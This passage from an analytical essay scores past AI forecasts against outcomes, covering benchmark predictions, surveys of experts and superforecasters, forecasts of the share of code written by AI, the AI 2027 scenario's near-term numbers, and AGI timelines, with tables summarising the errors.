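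Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models and more training on mathematics, and estimated how much each could add. He found a gain of 14 percentage points easy to imagine, and the actual gain was 18. His method resembles Moore's in 1975, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. With only two questions, he may also have been lucky.

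The forecast's score also depended on the contest's rules. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own programs scored 84.3 percent on MATH. That result didn't count because the contest didn't allow calculators. The rule makes sense for a test of mathematical reasoning, but people who use AI for mathematics can give it a calculator.

### Experts, superforecasters and a simple formula

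A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

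| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underpredicted progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. Giving a low probability to one thing that then happened wouldn't show that a forecaster was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, because they all depended on how fast language models improved.

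The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they captured 10,000.

Individual participants also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat the formula either. This agrees with the earlier evidence that trend forecasts do better than expert opinion. However, the comparison covers all 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, so it doesn't show that the formula would have predicted the sudden jump in MATH scores.

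### A better year for benchmark forecasts

By 2025 forecasters had learned to expect fast progress. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them early in an AI career, to forecast the best results on five benchmarks by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the outcomes. Two of the starting scores have a second figure because OpenAI announced o3, a much better model, around the time of the survey.

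| Benchmark | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

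Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. So the common belief that forecasters underestimate AI is true of the test scores people forecast in 2021 and 2022, but only partly true of those they forecast for 2025.

These forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. A group like this may do well in a year of rapid progress without having much skill. But those with later dates predicted benchmark scores about as well as those with earlier dates, so we can't use accuracy on benchmarks to decide whose date for human-level AI to believe.

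The survey's forecasts of AI's effects had larger errors. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. One cause was that the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

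Although the forecasters expected AI to transform the world within a few years, they underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also overestimated how much the public would worry, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6 percent did.

### What researchers expected of tasks and jobs

Surveys of AI researchers include milestones that are much closer to real work than test scores are. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2018) reported a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, who gave an even chance that AI would write high-school essays by 2026, drive trucks by 2027, work in retail by 2031 and work as a surgeon by 2053. Chatbots were writing passable school essays by 2023, about three years early. The dates for the three jobs haven't passed yet.

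In 2016 the researchers expected AI to need until about 2060 to do original mathematics well enough for the best journals. That now looks decades too late. In January 2026 Cotra, the METR researcher, predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI had proved dozens of theorems by the summer, and that she decided her forecast had failed. When she checked more carefully, she found the result more ambiguous. The 2016 milestone is also harder to meet than hers, because it requires AI to do such work routinely and to choose the theorems itself.

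A later survey shows how unreliable forecasts about whole jobs can be. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also by Grace and colleagues, reports what 2,778 researchers predicted in 2023. They gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The 69-year gap therefore comes from how people think about the question.

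In the survey a year earlier, the researchers' date for all tasks had been 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but nobody had measured a change in that time that would explain a 13-year shift in the forecast.

### The year of agents and the decade of agents

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the blog post *Reflections* that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Others in the industry called 2025 the year of agents. Because Altman wrote "may", no outcome could strictly prove the forecast wrong, but most readers took it as a real expectation.

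The forecast that AI agents would join the workforce came true if having a product on sale is enough. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025, and by September it was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. Agents for everyday tasks did much worse. OpenAI launched one in July that could book a trip, but such agents struggled to attract many users, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). If joining the workforce means finishing ordinary paid projects alone, the forecast was clearly wrong, since the best agent that October completed only 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

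Karpathy answered on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this would be the decade of agents, not the year. He meant an agent that someone could hire like an employee or intern. Altman was using a different standard, so both could be right. Karpathy's forecast runs until about 2035.

Agents were already on sale when Karpathy said they would take a decade, so by the loose standard we used for Altman, his forecast was wrong. He was also too pessimistic about the near future of programming. In the interview he said agents had been little help with his latest project, but in January 2026 he wrote on X that their share of his code had risen from about 20 percent in November to about 80 percent in December. He still had to supervise them, so this doesn't refute his longer forecast.

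### Who writes the code

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more precise forecast in March 2025. He expected AI to be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. In twelve months, he said, it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code", though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

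This forecast is more about adoption than ability, because the share depends on how many programmers use AI and what they use it for. It also depends on whose code we count.

| Period | Code counted | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Python functions by US developers on GitHub | 29% |
| October 2025 | Code merged at Anthropic, an outside estimate | About 50% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | Code merged at 425 organizations | 22% |
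| First quarter of 2026 | Code at more than 400 organizations | 27% or 34% |
| May 2026 | Code merged at Anthropic | Over 80% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Code at more than 500 organizations | 52% |

The GitHub figure comes from *Who is using AI to code?*, in which Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize AI's style in over 30 million contributions. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates the figure to the last quarter of 2024, before Amodei spoke. The figures for hundreds of organizations come from DX, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work. DX's *AI-assisted engineering* (2025) reports the 22 percent figure, and Reock (2026) reports the later rise to 52 percent in *State of AI Impact in Engineering*.

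DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports 27.4 percent for the first quarter of 2026, while Reock reports 34 percent. The companies in DX's sample changed between reports, which may explain part of the steep rise.

Amodei's forecast, read as a claim about all code, was wrong by a wide margin at six months. In the second quarter of 2026, about seven to nine months after his deadline, the share was only a little over half. It would reach 90 percent at about the end of 2026 if it kept rising by 18 percentage points a quarter, as it did that spring, but shares usually rise more slowly as they approach 100 percent.

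We can also read the forecast generously, as one about Anthropic alone. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast was "absolutely true" within the company, then qualified this to "many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* instead estimated that AIs wrote about 50 percent of the company's merged code on average, though including single-use scripts would bring the figure closer to 90.

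In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026), but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share at more than 80 percent in May 2026. An official count is better evidence than a post on X, so Amodei's forecast of 90 percent probably missed its date even at his own company.

Redwood Research, which was more sceptical than Amodei, expected Anthropic to reach 90 percent between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the original forecast. If the official figure for May was below 90 percent, Redwood's forecast was either slightly too early or only just right. It was much closer than Amodei's, but Redwood had seven more months of evidence.

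Even with a correct forecast of the share, an employer wouldn't have known how much faster its programmers would work. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At the organizations in the DX data, output rose 37 percent in a year, while the share of time spent on new features stayed flat. Reock found that reviews had slowed and that developers had less confidence in the changes they released.

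### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. It describes AI taking over programming at a leading company and then improving itself to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario also includes numbers for 2025 and 2026, so the group can check progress against them long before the predicted superintelligence.

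They measure the pace of progress relative to the scenario. If a quantity was predicted to reach some level in six months and takes nine, the pace is 6/9, or 67 percent. In February 2026 they put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65 percent, averaged across categories. Averaging the 15 individual forecasts instead gave 75 percent, but seven of them were about computing power, so it dominated that average.

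The largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The scenario was also right that few people would use agents for personal errands and that agents in general would be impressive but unreliable. Although its authors expected an extreme future, they predicted the weak adoption of general agents in 2025 better than much of the industry did.

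AI 2027 contained a mistake in one of its graphs that affects another of its scores. METR's time horizons at 80 percent success were growing at 66 percent of the pace shown in the published curve, and at 104 percent of the pace in a corrected curve from the same model. Both comparisons are legitimate, but readers in April 2025 saw the first curve.

Later in the year, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate of the pace to 70 to 90 percent. By then the group had dropped the old benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, including the one that had gone worst, so the two grades aren't directly comparable. The group also counts some clear misses. The scenario expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but it had not done so. Like the forecasters in AI Digest's survey, the group had also greatly overestimated how many Americans would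 name technology as the most important problem.

Outsiders have graded the scenario about as generously as its authors did. One reader, who reviewed it in November 2025, later said he would have put the pace at 75 to 80 percent. Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier essay, *Situational Awareness* (2024), predicted human-level AI by 2027. A two-year scorecard of that essay (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade.

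Forecasters who grade themselves don't always give themselves high scores. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts for the following year and counts 33 of them (48 percent) as full hits. That is far below the 82 percent Kurzweil gave himself, although the forecasts are too varied to compare.

None of these grades covers the main claim of *AI 2027*, that AI will start to improve itself quickly, because the predicted date hasn't come. A scenario can be right about revenue and test scores for two years and still be wrong about that.

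### How a trend becomes a date for a job

The AI Futures Project's most important milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The group's simplest method shows how much judgement such a date contains. Let u be the uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A value of 1 means no help, so the model tracks u − 1 and assumes that it doubles every d months. If the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

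months = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

In mid-2026, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. On those estimates, uplift would reach the threshold in 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is spring 2028.

The formula is a trend forecast, but its inputs are mostly opinions. Starting from the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 shortens the wait to 13 months. Starting from Kokotajlo's own rough lower bound of 1.04, taken from METR's study of developers, lengthens it to 44 months. METR's first trial also showed that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. The threshold of 20 is a guess about a whole job, since nobody has observed an uplift that large.

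Two other methods, which extrapolate trends in revenue and time horizons, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this agreement striking and became slightly more confident. But the same people guessed the thresholds for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project admits that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In a round that opened on 20 April 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success on METR's measure, up from 1.5 hours at the time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

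The question stays open until 31 December, but the forecast was almost certainly too low. GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of a work week. If requiring 80 percent success shortens that horizon by the same factor as it did for GPT-5, the result is about seven hours. The experts had not expected eight hours until 2030, and the superforecasters had not expected it until 2028. The comparison is rough because METR's tasks are new.

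The same panel's questions about employment will take longer to settle. One is about the share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies who will have a year or less of experience. The median expert expected the share to stay close to its current low level, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Some attribute that low level to AI, but interest rates and earlier overhiring also affect the share, so even a correct forecast would be little evidence of what agents can do.

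### Forecasts that are still open

Dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ by decades, partly because the term covers very different machines.

| Forecaster | What the machine can do | Date | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI": the kinds of thinking people can typically do | 65% before 2028, provisionally | Judgement |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any remote work | 2027 to 2029, with 70 to 80% confidence | Trends, plus judgement about jobs |
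| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Replace software engineers at the leading AI company | Median of mid-2028 | Trend, plus a guessed threshold |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 to 2029 | Judgement |
| Redwood Research, October 2025 | Do all research engineering at the leading AI company | Median of about 2032 | Judgement |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Beat 90% of professionals at nearly all useful tasks in every desk job | Median of 2050, if before 2100 | Judgement |

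Hassabis and Legg co-founded DeepMind. Hassabis's date appears in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He has proposed testing whether an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which is a demanding standard. Legg's 65 percent, which Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), is for a much easier one. Legg had named 2028 as a likely date for human-level AI in blog posts more than a decade earlier, so his forecast hasn't kept moving later.

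The panel's definition also requires that the machine cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and the forecast is met when most panellists agree that such a system exists. The median expert gives this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100, and the median date of 2050 assumes that it does. For the overall chance to reach 50 percent, the conditional probability must reach 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8). The experts' conditional probabilities are 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s.

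Nearly all of these are capability forecasts about whole jobs, and even the two that start from a trend need a judgement about what level is enough. The panel's forecast for task lengths proved too slow within three weeks, which is a reason to suspect its later dates are also too late. But task length is a measured quantity and the panel defines AGI as a set of complete jobs, so an error about one may not carry over to the other.

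The last table orders the scored forecasts by how far they are from a test. The share of code counts as adoption, and the time horizon counts as a task.

| Type of question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 12.7% on MATH in June 2022 | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| Test score | 57.1% on MMLU in June 2022 | About 68% | 11 points too low |
| Test score | 62% on Cybench in 2025 | 82% | 20 points too low |
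| Test score | 60% on OSWorld in 2025 | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Test score | 40% on FrontierMath in 2025 | 40.7% | Under 1 point |
| Test score | 88% on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Task | School essays by 2026 | About 2023 | About 3 years too late |
| Task | Olympiad gold: experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 | Too pessimistic |
| Task | 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May | Almost certainly too low |
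| Job | Agents "join the workforce" in 2025 | On sale and useful in programming, but dependent on supervision | None by a loose standard, too early by a strict one |
| Job | AI does all desk jobs | Open | Not yet known |
| Adoption | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | 52% in the second quarter of 2026 | At least 7 months too early |
| Adoption | $16 billion in revenue for three AI companies in 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too low by almost half |
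| Adoption | 2% of Americans call technology the top problem in 2025 | About 0.6% | About three times too high |
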